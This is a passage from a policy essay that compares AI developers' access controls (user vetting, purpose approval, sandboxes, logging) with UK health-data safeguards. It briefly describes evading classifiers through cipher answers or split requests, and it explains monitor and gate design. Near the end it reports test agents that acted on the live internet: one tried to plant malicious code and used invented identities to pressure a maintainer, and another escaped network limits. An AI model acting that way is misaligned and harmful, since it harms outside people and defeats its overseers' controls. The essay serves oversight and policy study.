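All these programmes approve a customer first and then relax the safeguards for a broad field of work. Wybitul instead proposes a system that compares a user's credentials with the risk category of each answer, so it would decide on access much later and much more often.

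Wybitul suggests starting with two categories of content. Standard content, which includes ordinary programming, would need no verification. High-risk content would cover advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and any cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks. To receive it, a user would confirm an organisational email address, and an authorised representative of the organisation would vouch for the user's affiliation. Outside companies that already verify identities would carry out the checks. The developer would publish the requirements so that people could obtain credentials before they needed them.

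A system like this depends on recognising risky answers. Developers could use a separate classifier, but it has to be fast and cheap to run, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors. A user might evade it by getting the model to answer in a cipher that the classifier can't decode. Wybitul proposes building the detector into the model instead. During training, a small module inside the model would learn only from examples of a risky field, and a gate would learn to switch that module on whenever the field came up. A program outside the model would monitor the gate and stop the answer if the module was switched on for a user without the right credentials.

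The underlying technique, gradient routing, has shown promise in smaller models. Wybitul acknowledges that nobody has yet shown it to work in large models with this kind of gate, and that the gate might open for harmless questions or stay shut for dangerous ones.

Even if access checks were enforced perfectly, they would still rely on credentials, which show where someone works but almost nothing about their competence or intent. The two-category version is also too coarse, since passing one institutional check would give someone access to everything in the high-risk category. Read literally, it would give a bank's security tester access to advanced bioengineering capabilities as well as exploits.

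Current programmes avoid that mistake. Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards for the people it vets and leaves its biology safeguards in place, and OpenAI takes separate applications for the two fields. Wybitul's finer categories would improve on this if they also separated specialisms within a field. Wybitul admits that any such scheme would create privacy problems and unequal access, and hopes that better verification will reduce them. But better verification may make both worse, because it usually requires more personal information and credentials that fewer people have.

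### Who decides

Until June 2026 the American AI companies chose their own users. On 2 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic was extending access to its Mythos model to organisations in 15 countries, which would bring the total to about 200. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders can use the best tools.

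Anthropic unveiled two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and pitched Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos for general use. Within days, on 12 June, the White House ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic took them offline for everyone, including Americans. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company called the order disproportionate.

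Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) traced the decision to worries about Chinese access and, reportedly, a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the decision.

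On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, supposedly the safer model, stayed offline for a time. The same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the government had approved. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained that officials were choosing company by company with no law, process or oversight.

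By July the arrangement seemed to be spreading. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of their cyber programmes. According to a copy of the CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House called participation voluntary, and an official denied that it approves companies' releases. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's models may treat a voluntary request as an order.

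Firms then wanted to know how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion over the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives members access to advanced models before the public. The government finalised a related framework for testing new models in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted it released. Large companies had seen it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers, so those developers could not prepare for its rules.

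The arrangements were more settled by October. Anthropic had made a later model, Fable 5.1, generally available, and the company's published rules included the US government in vetting only for the Specialized tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members would move into that tier.

It is reasonable to involve a government in vetting applicants, because it may know from its intelligence services that an applicant works for a hostile state, which a company can't find out from a business register. A government also has no commercial reason to approve applicants. But it doesn't need to keep the list of approved users secret to have these advantages. In Britain, a public authority accredits researchers to use official data under published criteria, and it publishes their names. A government could likewise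 publish its criteria for AI access and withhold only the intelligence behind a particular refusal.

Companies publish more than the White House did, but they also judge their own mistakes. Anthropic's July rules show that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Its October rules let rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but the new application goes back to Anthropic. Neither the companies nor the White House has announced an independent appeals process.

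### Hard cases

*A competent insider with bad intent* has a real job, the right certificates and a clean record, and would pass nearly every check described above. A possible example is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

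Strict vetting still reduces the total risk. In the earlier invented example, 5,000 users each had a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out a grave attack, which gave a 39% chance of at least one attack. If vetting cut each user's chance by 90%, the chance of at least one attack would fall to about 5%. That generously assumes vetting works as well on skilled insiders as on crude impostors. If vetting also wrongly rejected 2% of honest applicants, about 100 of them would lose access, in a group that would contain only half an attacker on average.

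For insiders, a developer therefore has to depend mostly on controls after admission: supervision by colleagues, records of use, and limits on what one person can do alone. OpenAI's biology terms, which include insider-risk controls and 24-hour reporting, take a similar approach. Proof of competence can even mislead a developer about who is safe. In a data service, skilled users are less likely to disclose data by accident, but a certificate in offensive security also shows that its holder would know how to use a stolen exploit.

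An independent researcher who finds flaws in open-source software at home may be as skilled and honest as anyone at a large firm, but has no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic treats such researchers comparatively well. Defense Access includes its Mythos models and lets them confirm that a flaw is real, though developing full exploits requires the Red Team tier. Claims Journal describes the eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities, which would favour established researchers over newcomers.

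OpenAI is stricter. Individuals can get Daybreak Blue, but that tier doesn't reduce refusals on its most recent models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Independent scientists can't get special access for biology work, because OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with service agreements. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

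Whether this exclusion is justified depends on the field. In cyber security it is a serious loss, since each extra defender may find flaws that others miss. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. An individual can also build a public record of honest work, because software makers credit the people who report flaws to them. Developers could give more weight to that record and start newcomers with less access, as the UK does with provisional accreditation. Biologists have no record as convenient as this, and a person who works alone has no colleagues to notice a change. Requiring applicants to belong to an institution is therefore easier to defend in biology, provided that small and poorly funded institutions can qualify.

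Under the order of 12 June, a French security researcher at an American bank could not have used Mythos 5, even if the bank had vouched for them. Nationality is weak evidence of competence or intent. It may affect accountability, because a government has less power over someone who can go home to a country that won't extradite them, and a foreign state may put pressure on its own citizens. Those concerns apply much more to some countries than to others, but the order covered all foreign countries.

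A rule about nationality is also hard to apply for a developer that sells to organisations, because their staff may come from anywhere. The rules Anthropic published in October don't list citizenship as a requirement, and the company accepts passports and national identity cards as proof of identity. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* instead limits access by location, opening its academic plan to laboratories at US universities. A French virologist can therefore apply through a university laboratory in Boston, but an American virologist at a Paris university cannot use that plan.

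A researcher's location is a better guide than their nationality because it helps determine which institution supervises them and which courts can act quickly, but it is still a rough guide. A developer could admit a well-run laboratory abroad if the host government agreed to investigate misuse and the laboratory accepted inspections. The researcher's nationality would then matter only if there was specific evidence against them or a serious risk of coercion.

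## Safe projects: approving the purpose

Project approval judges the proposed work separately from the person proposing it. A virologist can pass every check on identity, skill and supervision and still propose work that a custodian ought to refuse. A data service asks what the researcher wants to find out, whether the law allows it, who would benefit, and whether the records requested could answer the question. AI developers have begun to ask some of these questions, but mostly about the kind of work a customer does rather than a specific project.

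### What a data service tests

The UK's scheme for official data applies five published criteria to each project. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), the panel that oversees the scheme asks whether the project:

1. has a public benefit;
2. has analytical merit;
3. is feasible;
4. deals adequately with any risk to privacy;
5. has completed a formal ethical review.

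Public benefit is also a legal condition, because the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share records for research only if the research is in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* gives examples of what qualifies, such as improving the evidence for a public policy or checking an existing study. A lender that wanted records only to choose which streets to advertise in would probably not qualify, however well it protected the records.

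The feasibility test is meant to catch projects that have a worthy aim but a method that cannot achieve it. The application form used to give researchers a single 1,000-word box to describe their methods. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel newsletter November 2022* (2022) announced a new form with specific questions, including whether the research could produce the benefit the applicant claims.

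Researchers with a good question can still ask for more data than they need. Someone studying asthma in children is unlikely to need the psychiatric records of the children's grandparents. In June 2026 NHS England asked its data advisory group whether one applicant had justified the data it wanted and kept the request to a minimum. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026) record that the group had significant concerns and advised against giving access.

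These tests need not take long. At the start of 2021 the accreditation panel considered projects at monthly meetings, and applicants waited six to eight weeks. The panel then let officials approve projects that clearly met the criteria and began assessing the rest online. The UK Statistics Authority's *Successes of the Research Accreditation Panel 2021* reports that the wait fell to four days. The number of projects accredited rose from 23 in 2019 to 122 in 2020 and 170 in 2021.

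Those four days cover only accreditation. Applicants normally need the data owner's agreement first, and they may have to revise their plans. Published times can also leave out some of the delay. NHS Digital's *Data Access Request Service (DARS)*, for instance, doesn't count the time an applicant spends explaining the purpose more clearly.

Refusal rates are harder to find. The UK Statistics Authority has committed to publishing summaries of rejected applications with the reasons, but its account of 2021 gives only the number of approvals. Even a published rate would be hard to interpret, because staff at the secure facilities check applications first, and some weak proposals presumably never reach the panel.

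### One plus four safes

The framework sets no order among its five questions, but Ritchie and Tava suggest in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* that purpose should come first. They ask people on their training courses to rank the five, and over the years participants have made a good case for each. Their teaching usually puts "safe people" first. A long public consultation in Australia, where the federal government wanted its departments to share more data, challenged this view. Most of the concerns people raised were about what the data would be used for.

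Ritchie and Tava conclude that the decision whether to share data at all depends on weighing the project's expected benefit to society against the possible loss of privacy. Controls on people, settings and outputs then put that decision into practice, and the level of detail in the data is decided last.

Considering the purpose first is sensible, because a custodian has no reason to design a secure room for a purpose it would never support. The Australian evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Ritchie and Tava's list of concerns about projects includes whether to trust the users, which is a question about people, and how to stop them reusing data for something else, which depends heavily on the setting. Ritchie and Tava also acknowledge that many of the costs and benefits can't be measured, so a custodian can answer the question they put first less precisely than the others.

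Approving the purpose provides very little protection on its own, because an approval can't restrain someone who ignores it. In 2026, sellers advertised UK Biobank records online, and those records had come from approved projects. The phrase "one plus four" could also wrongly suggest that approving the purpose provides most of the protection.

The argument for starting with purpose may be stronger for AI than for data. Suppose a developer's reviewer sees that a vetted user has asked for a working exploit. If the developer knows that the user is testing a particular bank's payment system this month, the reviewer can check whether the exploit fits that work. Without a stated purpose, the reviewer knows only that people in the user's profession sometimes need exploits.

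### How UK Biobank's approvals became broader

UK Biobank holds health information on 500,000 volunteers and shares it with researchers around the world. When it opened in 2012, researchers had to state a question in advance and received a specific dataset to answer it. UK Biobank (2026) calls this a "hypothesis-testing" approach. A team that wanted to know whether exercise protects against diabetes might have received variables on exercise, diabetes and anything likely to distort the comparison.

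In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data on the volunteers became available, UK Biobank's Access Committee agreed to a "hypothesis-generating" approach, which let researchers obtain broad datasets for exploratory analysis. This made good scientific sense because geneticists often scan the whole genome for links to a disease without knowing where they will find them. Applications from abroad increased substantially, particularly from the United States.

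The change removed an automatic control. Under the old approach, if the diabetes team became more interested in dementia, it would have had to request more variables, so UK Biobank would have learned of the new interest. A team with a broad dataset can switch topics without telling anyone. UK Biobank's epidemiologists still review each application, but an approval to explore how genes affect health excludes very little. Projects do not each go to their own ethics committee either. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* confirms that UK Biobank grants access under the wider approval it already holds.

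UK Biobank distinguishes several ways researchers have gone outside their approved scope. Some did other health research that would probably have qualified if they had asked. Others did work that was not health research, or that was lawful in their own country but forbidden by their contract with UK Biobank. The first kind may do no harm, but the public list of approved projects then no longer shows what people are doing with the data.

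To detect such changes, UK Biobank compares publications and patents with the approved application and asks the institution to explain any mismatch. This can catch an honest researcher whose interests have shifted, but often only after the work is finished, and it can't catch someone who never publishes. Institutions must also declare that they are complying with the contract. UK Biobank calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, although they are made only once a year.

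Exploratory research can be approved on tighter terms. The UK Statistics Authority accredits exploratory projects, but its *Public Registers* note that such projects cannot publish outputs. A team that finds something interesting would presumably need a further approval, with a defined question, before reporting the result.

### Approving a type of work

An ordinary account with an AI developer has no approved purpose, and most users never have to explain what they use it for. Someone can use the same subscription to plan a school lesson and to check a bank's software for flaws.

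Anthropic's vetted programme for cyber security goes a step further by approving types of work. Anthropic divides them into three tiers:

| Tier | Work the tier covers | Work that needs a higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, building detection tools, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, exploit development, other offensive tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
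| Specialized | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | None |

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, though this will mostly catch criminals careless enough to reveal their intent. The classifiers may not catch every violation of these rules on use, and Anthropic warns that they may still block some work that a tier allows.

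Approving a type of work suits defenders who can't predict what they will need. An analyst who finds unfamiliar software on a hospital's network can't wait four days for a panel, or describe the project before knowing what the software does. Data services sometimes approve types of work too. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026) from April record broad support for a "precedent" covering OpenSAFELY, a service that analyses patient records. Requests that met set criteria and weren't excluded would no longer need individual review by the advisory group.

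The weakness is that a tier does not specify the target. Anthropic may know that a tester's job includes writing exploits without knowing whose system a particular exploit is for. The owner's consent normally separates a security test from a crime. Anthropic therefore requires companies and governments with their own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is project approval, but it comes from the system's owner, and applicants give Anthropic only a general confirmation. Anthropic could instead ask testers to enter a reference to the written authorisation at the start of each job. That would add little work, since professional testers normally have written authorisation already, and it would give reviewers something to compare the requests with.

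Other parts of Anthropic's programme work more like a data service. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients needs separate approval for each service it offers, and must describe who operates the model and what customers receive. Anthropic also considers who the work is ultimately for, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Applicants for the Specialized tier must list the activities they cannot carry out in the Red Team tier. NHS England put a similar question to its advisers, about records rather than capabilities.

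The more dangerous tiers take longer to approve. Anthropic's target is two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team, though high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized.

OpenAI asks for more detail about purpose in its biodefence programme, which gives selected developers free use of its GPT-Rosalind model. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the uses OpenAI wants to support, including modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early, screening and developing medical countermeasures. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants must explain who will do what, when, where and why, describe what success would look like, and answer questions about biosecurity and access controls. Government teams need an approved public health or biodefence mission.

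The form resembles an application for official data, but it also serves as a grant application, so it may be better at finding promising projects than at setting limits on them. OpenAI's announcement lists the uses OpenAI favours but not what the model would still refuse. "Defensive" is also a broad word. One partner, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, plans to use the model in screening altered enzymes, partly for treatments and partly to characterise emerging biological threats. Characterising a threat could also show how to make it worse.

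OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. Data services generally want publication too, because it delivers the public benefit and lets others check the work. In biology, however, some results are dangerous in themselves, so approvers should specify who reviews them before anyone else sees them.

### A vaccine laboratory and a restricted virus

Suppose a laboratory wants a model's help to develop a vaccine against a virus that only licensed sites may hold. The case is invented, but OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, whose work on faster vaccine development includes the response to an Ebola outbreak. An approval that only said "vaccine research" would cover nearly anything a virologist might ask. A useful one would need terms that somebody could later compare with the work:

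| Term | What the approval might state | Sign that the work has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A vaccine against one named virus, and why a harmless relative would not do | Questions about other viruses |
| Place | The laboratory, its licence and its safety committee's approval | Work at another site, or a lapsed licence |
| Permitted tasks | Choosing a viral protein to target, analysing antibody results, planning tests of the vaccine | Repeated requests outside these tasks |
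| Excluded tasks | Making the virus spread more easily, escape immunity or resist drugs | Any such request, even as a step towards the vaccine |
| Duration | One year, for a named team | New users, or heavy use after the work should have ended |
| Results | Who reviews sensitive findings before release | A paper or shared file that skipped the review |

The excluded tasks are the hardest to define. A vaccine team has a legitimate reason to ask whether the virus could mutate in a way that makes the vaccine useless, but the answer might also help someone design such a virus. The approval could let the model analyse variants already circulating but not propose new ones. If the team later needed to study hypothetical variants, it would have to apply again and explain why the existing ones were not enough. A change of direction would then require a conversation with the custodian, a check that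 UK Biobank lost when it moved to broad datasets.

No single observer would see all of the drift. The developer can compare its logs with the list of permitted tasks, but a user could take an excluded question to an open-weight model, and the developer's logs would then contain only acceptable requests. The laboratory's safety officer might notice an unexpected order for materials without knowing what anyone had asked the model. The developer could regularly send that officer a summary of requests, sorted by task, and the officer could report changes in the experiments. Waiting to compare publications with the application, as UK Biobank does, would be too slow if the team had made a more dangerous virus.

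Most departures from the plan would probably be innocent, since research rarely goes as expected. If a request fell outside the permitted tasks but wasn't on the excluded list, the developer could ask for an explanation and let the rest of the work continue. If the request was for an excluded task, the developer should block it immediately and call the safety officer. Closing the whole account after the first odd request would be safer in one respect, but it could delay the vaccine during an outbreak.

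## Safe settings: controlling where the model runs and what it can reach

Researchers with an approved purpose can still break the rules or make mistakes, so data services also use technical limits to make it hard for them to take records away. AI developers can limit their users in similar ways. But unlike census records, an AI agent can act on outside systems in ways its user never asked for, so a safe setting for AI has to contain the model as well as the user.

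### How a trusted research environment works

For the health service in England, the Department of Health and Social Care (2023) calls these systems secure data environments. Genomics England runs one for outside researchers to use the genetic and health data in its National Genomic Research Library.

After completing training, a researcher receives a personal login, which Genomics England's *Data security* forbids them to share. The login opens a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the secure system. According to Genomics England's training material, researchers can work with the data there, paste text in and bring in packaged software, but they can't copy text out, share folders with their own computer or use the internet beyond a list of approved websites. The original ONS laboratory had no internet access. With an open connection, a researcher could upload records elsewhere and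 bypass the check on outgoing data.

To take results away, the researcher fills in a form and sends the files to the airlock, the checkpoint between the environment and the outside world. According to Genomics England's *What you can and can't export*, reviewers consider what the files are for, whether the amount of data fits that use, and whether anyone could re-identify a participant. They prefer totals and summaries. Genomics England's *Airlock enabling ethical and secure data access in clinical genomics research* explains that reviewers refuse the most sensitive types of data in most circumstances, examine the rest in proportion to the risk, and advise researchers on how to rework a refused file. This work takes staff time, which makes an airlock expensive to run. Incoming files also need some control, because a program from outside could damage the system or help its owner smuggle records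 out.

Genomics England also monitors logins and closes access for anyone who goes more than six months without an active project, under its *Research Network Code of Conduct* (2025). This removes forgotten accounts, which a thief could use without the owner noticing.

Genomics England forbids screenshots, but no setting on a remote computer can stop a researcher from photographing the monitor with a phone, so the organisation relies on deterrence. It can ban a whole institution if one user deliberately breaches security, and a researcher who tries to identify a participant could face a criminal charge or a heavy fine.

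### OpenSAFELY: analysis without seeing the records

OpenSAFELY narrows that gap by never showing researchers individual records. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* describes the system as of March 2023, when it covered the family doctors' records of more than 58 million people in England. The records stay on the servers of the companies that already manage them for doctors, and researchers send their analysis there.

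A researcher writes the analysis as code and tests it on dummy data, which are invented patient records. The code can use only variables that OpenSAFELY has prepared, so nobody can search the records freely. After NHS England approves the project, the system runs the code on the real records. The researcher sees only aggregated results, which two people check independently before release. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of all code run on patient records, and the code itself within a year.

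OpenSAFELY has four levels of access. Only developers at the companies that hold the health records can see the raw data. A few OpenSAFELY engineers can see a version without direct identifiers, and a similarly small group can see the extracts prepared for each study. Researchers can see only the fourth level, which holds the results.

The design excludes some people who could manage in an ordinary trusted research environment, because applicants must already know how to work with health records and write well-organised code. It is also less suited to open-ended exploration than to questions a researcher can specify in advance.

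An AI developer could copy the design for some defensive work. A company would submit its software, and a restricted model would look for flaws, build any exploit it needed to confirm them, and destroy the exploit inside the closed system. The company would receive a list of confirmed flaws and suggested repairs but never see the attack code, just as an OpenSAFELY researcher never sees a patient's record. The protection would be weaker than OpenSAFELY's because a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, and an attacker may need little else. In Ament and colleagues' experiment with Firefox, an open-weight model turned published fixes into working attacks. The design would also not suit a security tester who needs the exploit itself.

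### What the government expects of genomic data holders

In the UK, individual custodians are gradually losing some discretion over the choice of setting. *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, published by the Department of Health and Social Care on 2 July 2026, is guidance for government-funded holders of human genomic data. It covers how they should decide on applications, how approved users should reach the data, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. It also refers them to existing requirements on cyber security and staff vetting.

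The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarises the expected safeguards as secure data environments, controls on international access, and protective security based on the Five Safes. The authority called the guidance timely after concerns about UK Biobank. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that UK Biobank's research platform had been offline since April and was due to reopen in phases from September.

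A secure environment makes a decision about a foreign applicant easier to reverse. If a custodian sends a copy of the data abroad and later distrusts the recipient, it needs a foreign court or the recipient's goodwill to get the copy destroyed. If the researcher has only worked through a remote screen, the custodian can close the account the same day. The custodian still can't recover anything the researcher photographed or remembered, which is one reason to keep controls on international access even when the setting is secure.

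### Five settings for a model

AI developers choose their own settings. Kembery and Reed's grid ranges from a chat window to downloadable weights, but data services also use tighter arrangements. The following ranking extends the comparison to those arrangements. It is an analogy with data access, and developers have not adopted it as a scale.

| Setting, from tight to loose | What the custodian can see | What it can stop | What it can withdraw |
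|---|---|---|---|
| On-site use | Requests, answers and the person at the keyboard | Any answer, the session, and files leaving the room | Everything except what the user remembers |
| Isolated cloud workspace | Requests, answers and files, but not who is looking at the screen | Any answer, the session, and files at the airlock | All access and stored work, but not photographs or memories |
| Monitored remote service | Requests and answers, both live and afterwards | Any answer, and the account | Future use, but not answers already given |
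| Remote service without data retention | Requests and answers only while the system processes them | Any answer that an automatic check catches, and the account | Future use, with little evidence about past use |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing in practice, though it can sue over a broken licence | Nothing |

Developers lose the most control when they release a model's weights (the bottom row of the table), because they can't undo the release. But moving from an isolated workspace to a remote service matters almost as much for dangerous capabilities, because only the workspace has an airlock where a reviewer can stop an exploit before it reaches the user's own computer.

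Tighter settings don't suit every job. A defender responding to an attack on a hospital needs the model's help on the hospital's network, and moving the work to a sealed workspace would delay the response. A tester could work in a sealed workspace if it held a copy of the target system, but large companies' networks may be too complicated to copy. In biology, a workspace would suit the design of vaccine candidates, because a safety officer could review the finished designs in an airlock before they left. It would protect written instructions less well than health records, because one photographed page of instructions might contain most of what a misuser wanted, whereas one photographed row of a health database exposes a single patient.

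On-site use is the easiest setting to supervise but the hardest to offer widely. A developer could reasonably require it for a few projects that use the most dangerous biological capabilities, but not for thousands of security teams that need the model every day.

### Misuse logs and customers' secrets

Developers offer some business customers a remote service without data retention, which means the developer does not store requests and answers after processing them. Classifiers can still block a harmful answer as the model produces it, but without logs the developer cannot review past requests and answers.

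Reviewing past requests matters because, as Wybitul pointed out, an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A reviewer who can read a month of requests may recognise the pieces, whereas a classifier that examines each exchange alone may pass them all. Logs also help investigators find out which account produced the code used in an attack. Without logs, a developer may have to decide whether to close a hospital's account based on a single alarm that nobody can re-examine.

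Customers have good reasons to object to logs. A bank that uses a model to test its payment system sends the developer descriptions of flaws it has not yet fixed. If the developer stores them, a thief who breaks into its systems learns how to attack the bank, and perhaps hundreds of other customers. A biotechnology company may send unpublished inventions, and a hospital may send legally restricted patient information. OpenSAFELY can publish its logs because they contain code and no patient records, whereas requests to a model often contain the confidential information itself.

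Several compromises are possible, but each has a weakness. A developer can store only the exchanges that a classifier flags, but this misses a harmful task split across several exchanges, none of which looks bad enough to flag. It can delete everything after a few weeks, though a patient attacker could spread the work over a longer period. It can leave the full logs with the customer and ask for them if it becomes suspicious. That works for a careless employee at an honest firm, but a dishonest firm could alter the logs. Or it can store only the type of each request, such as "exploit development", and discard the text, much as a statistical office publishes totals and withholds individual records. The developer could then see a sudden rise in exploit requests, but not what they targeted.

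A developer that keeps full logs holds other people's sensitive data, and can apply the Five Safes to its own reviewers. It can limit which staff read the logs and for what purpose, make them work in a system that blocks copying, hide customers' names until there is cause for suspicion, and check what reviewers pass on to others. With those limits, it would be fair to require logging for access to exploit development or restricted biology, and to allow services that keep no logs for work that would do little harm if misused.

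### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often need more freedom than ordinary vetted users, because they may have to turn off a model's safeguards or examine its inner workings to find out what it can do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) assesses the security risks of giving them this access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security institute in London, produced the study with Google's support, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies.

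The matrix in the study compares eight kinds of access with eight risks. A high rating means that the access is a main route for the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it. Medium means that the access helps meaningfully, and low that it helps only indirectly. These are the ratings for five kinds of access and five of the risks:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its term |
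|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Tools and network connections | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

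Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that permission to change a model's internals carries the most. Someone with that permission can remove safety training or plant hidden behaviour that affects everyone who uses the model later. The researchers place sending requests and receiving answers among the least risky kinds of access overall.

That overall ranking could mislead a custodian mainly worried about a cyberattack or an epidemic, because several of the risks concern the developer's own property, such as theft of the model or its training methods. For bypassing safeguards, simple requests get the highest rating in the matrix. A custodian should therefore look at the columns that match the harm it wants to prevent. Hurel and colleagues also describe the ratings as indicative, since they rest on research, published incidents and expert opinion, and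 companies disclose few incidents.

Many of the recommended controls would be familiar to staff at a data service. They include session logs, environments that block exports, access limited to the evaluation's scope, and a fixed end date. Stolen logins and access that continues after a contract ends can make every other risk worse, so the study treats prompt removal of access as a core protection. Genomics England's six-month rule has the same purpose.

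In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. An evaluator inside the company can compare public claims with internal evidence, which someone who only sends requests can't do. The evaluator may also come across more confidential material. In the RUSI matrix, training data and evaluation results both have a high rating for accidental exposure, so this access needs the controls a careful company places on its own staff, including a separate account for each person and prompt removal of access when someone leaves the project.

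### Containing the model as well as the user

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues published work that focused on harm people cause, deliberately or by accident, and mostly set aside models that misbehave on their own. Two months later, agents being tested at the UK's AISI acted against real people.

AISI runs such tests in sandboxes, which its *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. In this case, the agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public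 software project and invented identities to put pressure on a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules, but some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

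AISI had opened the connection itself, so no agent broke out of the sandbox. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume after a first phase of work supported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default for these tests.

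OpenAI's problem was different because it had intended to keep its agent off the live internet. During a training run on 20 September, the agent got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a reasoned argument that an activity is safe enough, had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

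Only the assumption about internet access failed. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报's account of the pause, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Ritchie wanted overlapping controls at ONS for this situation. AISI had no comparable live monitoring in July, and its agents were active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

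OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the public service for software developers kept running. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to need more. According to IANS, OpenAI would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had testers attack the system again. 北京商报 reported that the company had added blocks at two layers and would begin a new training run instead of restarting the affected one. The pause ended on 1 October.

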